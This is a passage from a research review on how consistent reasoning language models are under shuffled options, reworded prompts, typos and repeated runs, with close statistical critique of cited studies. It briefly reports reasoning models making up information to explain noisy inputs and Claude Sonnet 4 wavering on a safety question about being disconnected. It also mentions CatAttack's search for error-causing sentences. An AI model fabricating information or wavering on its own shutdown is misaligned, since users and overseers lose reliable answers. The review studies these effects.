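After the options were shuffled, the 7B model lost 150 correct answers and gained 158. Ku takes this balance as a sign that the small models were answering somewhat randomly, rather than favouring certain positions. But a model that favoured option A would show the same balance, because shuffling moves the correct answer into position A on some questions and out of it on others. Better evidence against a position preference is that every model chose the five letters about equally often. The small models also often changed their answers when Ku simply repeated a prompt, so much of their 25 to 30% flip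 rate is probably run-to-run variation.

#### Questions without a factual answer

The order of answers seems to matter more when the question asks for a preference. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had models judge which of several answers was better. Reasoning models tended to favour the last answer, much more on questions of human preference than on factual ones. The paper suggests that the models treat earlier text as preliminary reasoning and later text as the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed a similar preference, so reasoning training may not be the cause.

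Prompting small models to reason can strengthen their preference for a position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated this preference in four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters as they made economic choices, where zero means no preference. When the prompt asked for an explanation before the choice, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger preference for the opposite position.

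Reasoning also generally made these models' choices more deterministic, which might have magnified slight preferences they already had. Such magnification can't explain why Qwen's preference reversed. These were small models prompted to reason, so the result may not apply to large models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

#### Options as a distraction

Even when the order of the options doesn't affect a model's answers, seeing the options can. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) removed the options from a test of keeping track of what different people believe. Scores rose substantially for models that were reasoning, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. When the options were visible, the reasoning models often tried to justify each one instead of working through the story.

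Inserted phrases can also influence a model's choice. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) inserted the words "let me think" between a pair of answers to history questions, just before the wrong one. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, kept its original judgement on only 62% of 100 items, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. The non-reasoning models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o kept theirs on at least 95%. Early reasoning models look more suggestible here, but o1-mini's judgements changed far more than its accuracy did, so some of the changes could be run-to-run variation.

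### Reworded questions

There is much less evidence on whether reasoning helps when someone rewords the question itself. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 paraphrased medical questions, but they did not test the same model without reasoning.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. The test included ten moral dilemmas, each worded in two equivalent ways, and the models had to give a yes-or-no verdict. Across the five models, both wordings received the same verdict in 48 of 50 cases with reasoning off or at its minimum, and in 46 with it on. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching pairs to nine.

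A difference of two pairs is no evidence that reasoning made the models less steady, because the verdicts sometimes changed between repeated runs of the same prompt and both results are close to the maximum. Across the study's dilemmas, Claude averaged only 33 reasoning tokens per reply, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so turning reasoning on barely changed how Claude produced its replies.

Madur found slightly more evidence that reasoning helps when details of the people in a dilemma changed, such as their nationality or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten such dilemmas without reasoning and on one with it. GPT-5.5 went from two to one. No model became less consistent, but the numbers are again very small.

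The benefit of reasoning was also uneven in *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026), which tests associative reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised every model's accuracy in English, but the gains were much smaller in Chinese, and the benefit was irregular when the researchers altered the questions.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly a source influences a model's answer. In all four models tested, sources with impossible statistics had almost as much influence as sources with valid ones, with or without reasoning. This suggests that a model can reason at length without checking important information in the prompt. The models did discount sources whose methods were described in a dubious way, and reasoning changed how much some aspects of presentation affected their answers.

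### Damaged text

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to typing errors. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning effort set to high on four benchmarks: GSM8K (arithmetic problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (common sense about physical objects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text).

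They introduced errors into one word in ten. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one from an adjacent key, so "reason" might become "reaspn". Swaps exchange two adjacent characters, as in "porblem". The table shows the percentage points lost to each type of error.

| Benchmark | Keyboard, reasoning off | Keyboard, reasoning on | Swaps, reasoning off | Swaps, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
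| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

On prompts without errors, GPT-5.4 was about 91% accurate with reasoning on or off. Keyboard noise lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning on, a larger drop than with reasoning off or for GPT-4o (8.0 points). Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, lost about as much. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage from noise.

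#### A small sample

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The paper used only 100 questions per benchmark and gives no confidence intervals for GPT-5.4. Under keyboard noise, the model lost 59 correct answers out of 400 with reasoning on and 37 with it off, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is roughly 3 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 11.

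Most of the difference also comes from HellaSwag, where reasoning made the loss 17 points larger. On PIQA, it made the loss 8 points smaller. The average loss was larger with reasoning for both kinds of error, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation, but any real effect could be much smaller than the one reported.

Other results in the paper show how unreliable samples of this size can be. When GPT-4o answered arithmetic problems directly, keyboard noise appeared to raise its accuracy from 42% to 50%. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, lost only about 1 point to keyboard noise on both BoolQ and GSM8K, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 11 points on BoolQ. Llama is probably not that much better than GPT-5.4 at reading misspelled passages.

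#### Why typing errors do harm

Zhu and colleagues trace the harm to how models divide text into tokens. A misspelling can split a familiar word into rare fragments. These fragments draw a large share of the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of the next. Filler such as "um" adds tokens without breaking up words, and had almost no effect on accuracy.

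The researchers could test this only on open models, whose internal workings they could inspect and alter. When they gave four small models the attention pattern from the clean prompt but left the damaged tokens in place, arithmetic accuracy got worse in three. Restoring both the attention and the tokens recovered 45 to 71% of the loss in three models.

But fragmentation can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. On Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned text broke up words more than swaps did, yet they lowered accuracy on arithmetic only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. Zhu and colleagues think the fragments do harm only when they are unfamiliar to the model.

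They did not test their explanation of the GPT-5.4 result, which is that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward. This explanation, the second of the two predictions above, remains plausible. Confirming it would require reasoning texts in which the model misreads a word and then builds on the mistake, but the evidence for GPT-5.4 consists only of its answers.

Some of the loss on arithmetic probably comes from errors that change the numbers in a problem. If a swap turns 14 into 41, the correct answer changes, but a model that reasons correctly from 41 is still marked wrong. The small open models failed 77% of the problems they had originally solved when a swap hit a number, and 33% otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 goes with the information in its prompt when this contradicts what it learned in training. A reasoning model might therefore solve the altered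 problem as written, while a model that has partly memorized the original gives the expected answer. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for any of the difference between GPT-5.4's two modes.

#### Whether reasoning makes it worse

Other evidence points to a small benefit or none. In the far larger Brittlebench test, Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly less accuracy to typing errors and similar damage when it was prompted to reason. Zhu and colleagues' own results for GPT-4o show no average benefit under keyboard noise. The model lost 21 correct answers out of 400 whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning. So reasoning probably gives little protection against damaged text. The claim that reasoning makes strong models more fragile rests mainly on results for GPT-5.4 and needs a larger test.

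Reasoning does not reliably protect agents either. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise to users' requests and to the output of agents' tools, and found no close relation between a model's reasoning ability and its robustness. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise, and sometimes made up information to make sense of it.

*AgentNoiseBench* attributes the problem to training data, which developers usually clean before teaching a model to reason. If that is right, a fairly simple remedy to try is adding typing errors to the training questions without changing the numbers. The rest of the method could stay the same, because the program that rewards replies checks only the answer and the layout.

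## Do reasoning models give the same answer when asked again?

Leading reasoning models from 2025 usually gave the same final answer when researchers repeated a question well within their ability. Their answers varied more on harder questions, and small reasoning models often changed theirs even on ordinary exam questions. Newer models can still vary when a request leaves room for interpretation, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the September 2026 test of loosely explained tasks.

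Two runs can match in their final answer, in whether that answer is correct, or in the reasoning behind it. If they choose different wrong options, their answers differ but both are still incorrect. If they choose the same option, they are both right or both wrong, but they can still have different reasons for choosing it, including a bad one.

### Why reinforcement learning may narrow a model's answers

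Reinforcement learning raises the probability of replies that earned an above-average reward, which leaves less probability for all the others. Researchers track the effect with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For example, a model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% has an entropy of 0.50. If training raises the common answer to 90%, entropy falls to 0.33. If it instead raises the rare answer to 30%, entropy rises to 0.61. According to *PEAR* (2025), Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, with training systematically lowering entropy when it rewarded replies that were already probable.

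Entropy often falls so far during this kind of training that researchers call it "entropy collapse". *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well. So a model that gives the same answer every time may be no more likely to be right.

Training can also make a model less consistent on hard questions at first. As with the agents described earlier, occasional successes replace steady failures.

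#### Success over many attempts

Giving a model many attempts at each problem is another way to look for narrowing. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set, and a trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 50% and the base model solves about 10%. With 32 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 97% and the trained model still solves 50%. The trained model is perfectly consistent, but it can no longer solve some problems that the base model occasionally solved.

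*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as reinforcement learning went on, and that the base model could already produce the reasoning the trained model used. Distillation, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), however, argues that reinforcement learning with a planned sequence of training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

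Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, looked for such a loss in four small models and found no consistent sign of it. Their figures still fit a milder narrowing. DeepScaleR, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 further trained with reinforcement learning, beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points with ten. II-Thought, trained in a similar way, gained 2.5 points with one attempt and lost 3.6 with ten. Both models seem mostly to have become more reliable on problems the starting model could already solve within ten attempts.

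Only S1.1-7B had a large gain at ten attempts, and it was trained to imitate written reasoning, without reinforcement learning. These results are not conclusive, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the gain at ten attempts shrank less on AIME 2025.

### Why long reasoning leaves room to diverge

Suppose two runs have a one in a thousand chance of choosing different tokens at each step. Their first 100 tokens will match about 90% of the time, but their first 10,000 will match only about one time in 22,000. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so at that rate two runs will almost never contain identical reasoning.

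A long reply can vary more as a whole than a short one, even if reinforcement learning makes each of its tokens more predictable. The entropy of a whole reply is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens. A 200-token reply with an average entropy of 0.5 per token has a total of 100, while a 10,000-token reply with only 0.05 per token has a total of 500.

Much of this variation is in phrasing and doesn't affect the answer. But *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was consistently higher at words such as "first", "because" and "however", which begin or connect steps in the reasoning, so runs are more likely to diverge where the model is choosing what to do next. Entropy also tended to be high when models checked or corrected their work, and a successful check can bring a run that went wrong back to the right answer. We therefore can't predict from length alone how often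 final answers will differ.

### Five answers to each LSAT question

In the law school entrance exam study described above, Ku tested final answers directly by asking each of the eight reasoning models all 1,037 questions five times and comparing the first answer with the majority answer. The numbers of first-answer errors in this table are calculated from Ku's percentages.

| Model | All five answers the same | Errors in first answers | Errors corrected by majority | Right answers lost to majority |
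|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 91.7% | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.9% | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92.8% | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.9% | 57 | 11 | 7 |
| R1 Distill 7B | 35.3% | 428 | 98 | 58 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 44.6% | 374 | 99 | 48 |

The five most accurate models gave the same answer all five times on about 92 to 95% of the questions. The two distilled models did so on 35% and 45%, although they also write out long reasoning. They are about a hundredth of DeepSeek-R1's size and learned by imitation, so the comparison can't show which difference made them less consistent.

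#### Are the errors deterministic?

Ku describes the strong models' errors as deterministic, with the same wrong answer typically appearing in all five samples. The results for GPT-5 don't support this. Its first answer was wrong on 28 questions, but the majority answer was right on 18 of them, so it could have repeated the same wrong answer five times on at most 10. The claim could be true of DeepSeek-R1, whose majority answer was still wrong on 21 of the 30 questions it first got wrong. It also fails for Claude Opus 4 on the separate 77-question exam, where the majority answer corrected two of five errors.

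GPT-5 did worse in this experiment than in the rest of the study. Its first answers were 97.3% correct (28 errors), whereas a separate single run of the same questions was 98.8% correct (12 errors). The paper's main text doesn't explain the gap. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur only about 2% of the time even if the two runs had no errors in common, which is the assumption most favourable to chance.

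The five samples also disagreed with each other more than separate runs did. GPT-5's samples disagreed on 75 questions, and the majority answer was right on at least 65 of them. Two of the five samples should therefore differ in correctness on at least 26 questions on average. GPT-5's runs with original and shuffled options differed on only five.

One possible cause is that the software lost or misread some replies in the five-sample experiment. If this happened to 1.5% of replies at random, all five would be intact on 92.7% of questions, which is almost exactly GPT-5's rate of unanimity. A majority vote would also correct nearly all the resulting errors without introducing new ones, as it did here. If so, GPT-5's actual answers were more consistent than the table suggests, and the ten or so errors that remained after the vote may be as repeatable as Ku believes. But this is a guess, and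 checking it would require a count of failed replies.

### Scores that change from run to run

Even a modest amount of inconsistency matters for short tests, and many claims about reasoning models rest on AIME, which has 30 problems a year (counting both papers). If a model has the same probability *a* of solving every problem, the standard error of its score on *n* problems is

√( *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n* ).

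With 30 problems, the standard error of a model's score is 9.1 points at 50% accuracy and 5.5 points at 90%. A model whose true accuracy is 50% could easily score 40% in one run and 60% in the next.

These figures are upper limits on how much the score varies when a model re-runs a fixed set of problems, because problems it almost always or almost never solves add little variation. The score's variance between runs is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the problems, divided by *n*, where *p* is the chance of solving each problem and *n* is the number of problems.

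Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too high for a 30-problem test, where the limit is about 9. The reported figure may instead be the gap between high and low scores. In their later results, based on ten runs per model, the largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points and most are between 3 and 7.

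The flip rate is the share of problems that only one of two runs solves. It can be calculated from the standard deviation of the score across runs, because it equals 2*n* times the variance, where *n* is the number of problems and the score is a fraction. DeepSeek-R1's 7B distilled version averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which implies a flip rate of about 24%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten runs.

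Averaging several runs makes comparisons much more reliable. Averaging ten reduces a standard deviation of 6.3 points to a standard error of 2.0, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. When they averaged runs this way, they found that most of the models trained from the 1.5B distilled model with reinforcement learning showed no significant gain over it. The developers of one of these models, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15%. Scores also varied by up to 8% between computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds.

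#### Does reinforcement learning reduce the variation?

Hochlehnert and colleagues published scores that allow a rough comparison, though they did not set out to answer this question. The table shows results on AMC 2023, a 40-problem competition, before and after reinforcement learning. Cells with two numbers show the range over several trained versions.

| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
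|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, base | 44.0% | 52.5% | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, base | 56.2% | 62.2–66.2% | 5.7 | 3.4–3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 30.0% | 58.0–59.5% | 9.0 | 1.6–4.5 |
| R1 Distill 1.5B | 71.5% | 69.2–79.5% | 3.9 | 3.3–6.0 |
| R1 Distill 7B | 91.5% | 90.0% | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Scores became steadier in all six cases where reinforcement learning started from one of these base models. For the 7B mathematics model, the implied flip rate fell from about 26% to about 10%. A fourth base model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, became less steady, but it had started at 2.5% accuracy, so its scores had almost no room to vary. Reinforcement learning did not steady the scores of models that had already learned to reason by distillation. On AIME 2024, the nine models trained from the 1.5B distilled model had an average standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 4.8 before this training.

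This is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes a base model's answers more repeatable, but the cause is uncertain. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the sampling settings separately for each training method, and a lower temperature would also reduce variation. Base models may also vary partly because they sometimes fail to state their answer in a form the software can read. The models were all small, and no comparable experiment in this report covers the leading models of 2026.

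### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Asking a model the same question again can expose errors that appear only occasionally, but not errors that recur in every run, so the two kinds need different remedies. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into these two kinds to study whether highly capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

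The split is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions. Write each reply *f* as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Let *y* be the same list for the correct answer and *f̄* the average of the model's replies. If ‖*u* − *v*‖² stands for the sum of the squared differences between two lists, then

average ‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *f̄*‖² + average ‖*f̄* − *f*‖².

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right, the squared bias, measures how far the average reply is from the correct answer. The second, the variance, measures how much individual replies differ from the average. Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all questions, divide it by the total error, and call the result "error-incoherence".

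| Replies when the correct answer is A | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is the most useful of the three, yet it has the highest error-incoherence because its few errors are all departures from its usual answer. When a model alternates between the right answer and a single wrong one, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. The measure describes what kind of errors remain, so a model with a high value may still rarely change its answer.

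For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used a similar split based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and they found the same trends with the version above. They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. On GPQA and MMLU, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets with three samples each, so their multiple-choice results mix run-to-run variation with prompt sensitivity. For SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and for a set of safety questions, they repeated the same task.

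#### Model size and difficulty

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell with model size. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest questions.

Rising accuracy could produce both trends by itself. Suppose a small model always misses one of ten easy questions and gets each of the others right 80% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 51%. If a larger model still always misses that question but gets each of the others right 99% of the time, its error-incoherence is only 8%, because most of the remaining error is consistent. On hard questions, improving accuracy on each one from 10% to 40% raises error-incoherence from 10% to 40% (assuming each question has only one possible wrong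 answer), because the model now sometimes gets right the questions it used to miss almost every time.

Consistent and inconsistent errors both generally shrank as models grew. On the hardest questions, consistent error shrank faster, leaving inconsistent error as the larger share. The paper's statement that larger models are often "more incoherent" refers to this share and doesn't mean that they became more erratic.

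#### Length of reasoning

The link between error-incoherence and reasoning length was more uniform. Across the models and tasks tested, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning or, for software tasks, more actions. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

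This still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent, because a run may grow long when the model was already confused or had found two plausible answers. But in the experiment that changed the reasoning allowance directly, larger allowances improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that longer replies were more often wrong. They suggest using length as a sign of a doubtful answer, which doesn't require length to be the cause of the errors.

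Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 replies from o4-mini on GPQA. As theory predicts, the variance, which is the inconsistent part of the error, was inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. A user can do this with exam questions, but it is much harder for an agent, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

#### Objections to the study

Critics mostly accepted the measurements but disputed what they meant. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the technical definition of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning, and that the paper and its publicity switch between the two. The last row of the table above supports this objection, because a model that is right 90% of the time and occasionally slips is not incoherent in any everyday sense.

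*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that a cause unrelated to the models could produce the same results, so the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. The effect of rising accuracy is a reason to take this objection seriously for the results on model size, but it doesn't explain why long and short runs of the same question differ. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but objects that one number combines failures with different causes and remedies.

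Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, defends simple definitions that researchers can measure. He expects trends in measured errors to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. A critic had noted that if a model had tiny bias and somewhat larger variance, nearly all of its small error would count as incoherent, and asked whether such a model should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, he has since suggested a narrower label, something like "cross-sample error-consistency". That name fits the measurements better. It also removes much of the apparent conflict with Ku's finding that strong models usually repeat their answers, because a model can repeat itself on 93% of questions and still have mostly inconsistent errors on the rest.

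A model's answer can be very unstable when no fact settles the question. In one of the study's examples, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample when asked a safety question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical.

### Agreement on the reasoning

There is far less evidence on whether models repeat their reasoning than on whether they repeat their answers. Ku measured unanimity only in the chosen letter, and Hägele and colleagues removed the reasoning before comparing replies to open-ended questions. Agent studies provide a little more evidence, since Rabanser and colleagues score whether an agent takes similar steps each time as well as whether it succeeds.

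Another experiment by Ku suggests that the quality of reasoning can vary considerably between runs. Ku trained a version of the 7B distilled model to rate reasoning, using the official explanations of exam answers, and had it choose the best of five replies to each of the 77 newer questions. The chosen replies were 63.6% accurate, compared with 51.9% for the first replies and 55.8% for a majority vote. On nine questions, the model chose a correct reply although the majority answer was wrong, and only one or two of the five replies to each had examined the options carefully.

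The gain over voting is six questions, so its size is uncertain. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee complete reasoning. In the ratings Ku used for training, where 1 meant the right judgement and the right reason for every option, reasoning that led to a correct answer averaged 0.89, compared with 0.47 for reasoning that led to a wrong one.

Outsiders can't easily run the same check on the strongest commercial models. When Ku tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they gave users only summaries of their reasoning, and comparing summaries doesn't reliably show whether the reasoning itself was similar. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking return their full reasoning, so researchers could compare the arguments in repeated runs that reach the same answer.

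## Which changes to a prompt still alter the answers of strong models?

Changes to a prompt's content now alter strong models' answers more than changes to its layout. In the clearest case from 2026, an online shop that promotes some products over others can still lead the best agents to buy a worse product than the one the user described. In 2024, adding an irrelevant detail to a school arithmetic problem made models much less accurate. This probably affects the newest models less, though there is less evidence for that. There is little sign that any of these effects has grown, although distracting material harmed some 2025 models' answers more when they reasoned for longer.

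A model is sometimes right to change its answer when the prompt changes. If a problem asks how many kiwis are fit to eat, adding that five are rotten should lower the answer. Adding that five are small should make no difference if the problem asks only how many kiwis someone has. Many of the experiments fall between these two cases, because the added text only hints at what the user wants.

### A useless clause in an arithmetic problem

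Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of irrelevant content in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of GSM8K's arithmetic problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They made another set by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

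The last column of the table divides accuracy with the useless clause by accuracy without it.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Useless clause added | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% | 27% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-27B, tuned | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% | 34% |
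| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% | 83% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues note that more recent models lost more points than older ones, as Phi-3-mini did compared with Phi-2. But Phi-2 had far fewer points to lose, and both models kept about a quarter of their accuracy. The strongest models kept much more. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, lost about 15 points, while GPT-4o lost 32. Every model saw eight worked examples before the problem. Examples lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance, so they may have lowered the scores of the two o1 models as well.

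Solved examples also didn't teach models to ignore the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, and the scores of the models they highlighted hardly changed. Eight solved problems, each with its own useless clause, didn't help Llama-3-8B either and slightly lowered a Phi-3 model's score.

#### Clauses that may not be useless

Some of the clauses are clearly irrelevant, so using them is an error. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and gave last year's total.

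Another problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Mirzadeh and colleagues count $60 as correct, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. This mistake is less obvious, because "if" presents the donation as a condition of the question, and people who set problems rarely state a condition for no reason. A careful person might well wonder whether the question was about only the remaining food. Testing people on the same problems would show how many of the clauses are as clearly irrelevant as the one about the small kiwis.

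#### Newer tests

Results from different versions of this test are hard to compare. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, did not release the problems with useless clauses, so anyone who repeats the test has to write new ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate them. A newer model could therefore score higher partly because the clauses in its version were less distracting.

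According to *GSM-SEM* (2026), most studies that alter GSM8K problems tested older or smaller models and found large effects, but the few leading models they included showed smaller declines. That fits the difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024. The effect has probably shrunk since then, but a fair comparison would require testing models from every year since 2024 on the same clauses.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the test to find where inside a model the clause causes errors. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text through 80 successive layers. As a control, they wrote neutral filler clauses with the same length and numbers. The filler was less distracting, so extra words and digits alone do not explain the errors.

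From the model's internal states on ordinary problems, Qu and Gomes distinguish four stages:

1. By layer 22, the model has dropped story details, such as names, and kept the structure of the problem.
2. By layer 36, it has planned which operations to carry out.
3. By layer 40, it has put the problem's numbers into the plan.
4. By layer 80, it has computed the answer.

To locate the second stage, they used two problems that differ by one operation. At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's representation of the longer problem with that of the shorter one, then let the model continue. Before layer 22, the swap had its full effect, as if the model had been given the shorter problem. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 21%, which suggests that the model had already taken most of its plan from the original text.

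The useless clause interferes with this planning stage. A small number of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, draw on the clause. Some push the model towards the wrong plan and others push against it. Strengthening the second group corrected 51% of the failures. The model also needs both groups for problems it normally solves, because disabling either one made its accuracy on them collapse.

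Qu and Gomes's diagnosis is more specific than that of Mirzadeh and colleagues, who suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. If Qu and Gomes are right, Llama-3.3-70B follows an orderly process in which one step easily goes wrong. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that models typically lack the ability to filter out irrelevant details before they reason. The heads that counteract the wrong plan suggest that Llama has some of that ability, but too little. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, however, and it is unclear whether leading models of 2026 fail at the same step when they do fail.

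### Unrelated sentences and longer reasoning

Adding unrelated sentences to mathematics problems can raise reasoning models' error rates, as the 2025 work on CatAttack showed. CatAttack is a method that searches for sentences that cause errors, so the results show that such sentences exist but are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary unrelated sentence would cause errors.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, also from 2025, found tasks on which distractors did more harm as models reasoned for longer. One possible explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to use irrelevant details. This would happen if the model tended to use every number in a problem or treat every sentence as a clue.

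But distraction doesn't always lengthen reasoning. In the *Reasoning Shift* experiments described earlier, a long additional input made gpt-oss-120b reason about half as much. Longer reasoning doesn't always increase distraction either, since the newer GPT models resisted a shop's steering better when they reasoned more. The effect of extra reasoning seems to depend on whether the model uses it to check the request or to look for ways to use the distraction.

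### Familiar problems with a new answer

Changing the numbers in a well-known problem makes the published answer wrong. If the new version is no harder, a model that memorised the original should do worse on it, while one that works out the answer should not. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most models scored lower on their new versions of GSM8K problems, and suggested that the originals may have leaked into the training data.

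The difference is small for the strongest models and may be partly chance. o1-preview scored 96.0% on the original problems and averaged 92.7% over the 50 new sets, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between sets. The original problems are in effect one more set of names and numbers, and a set's score would fall at least 3.3 points from the average by chance about 7% of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations* (2025), and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

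#### A stricter test of the same problems

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the original open models. They estimated the effect of the new versions with the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* · *V* + *u*.

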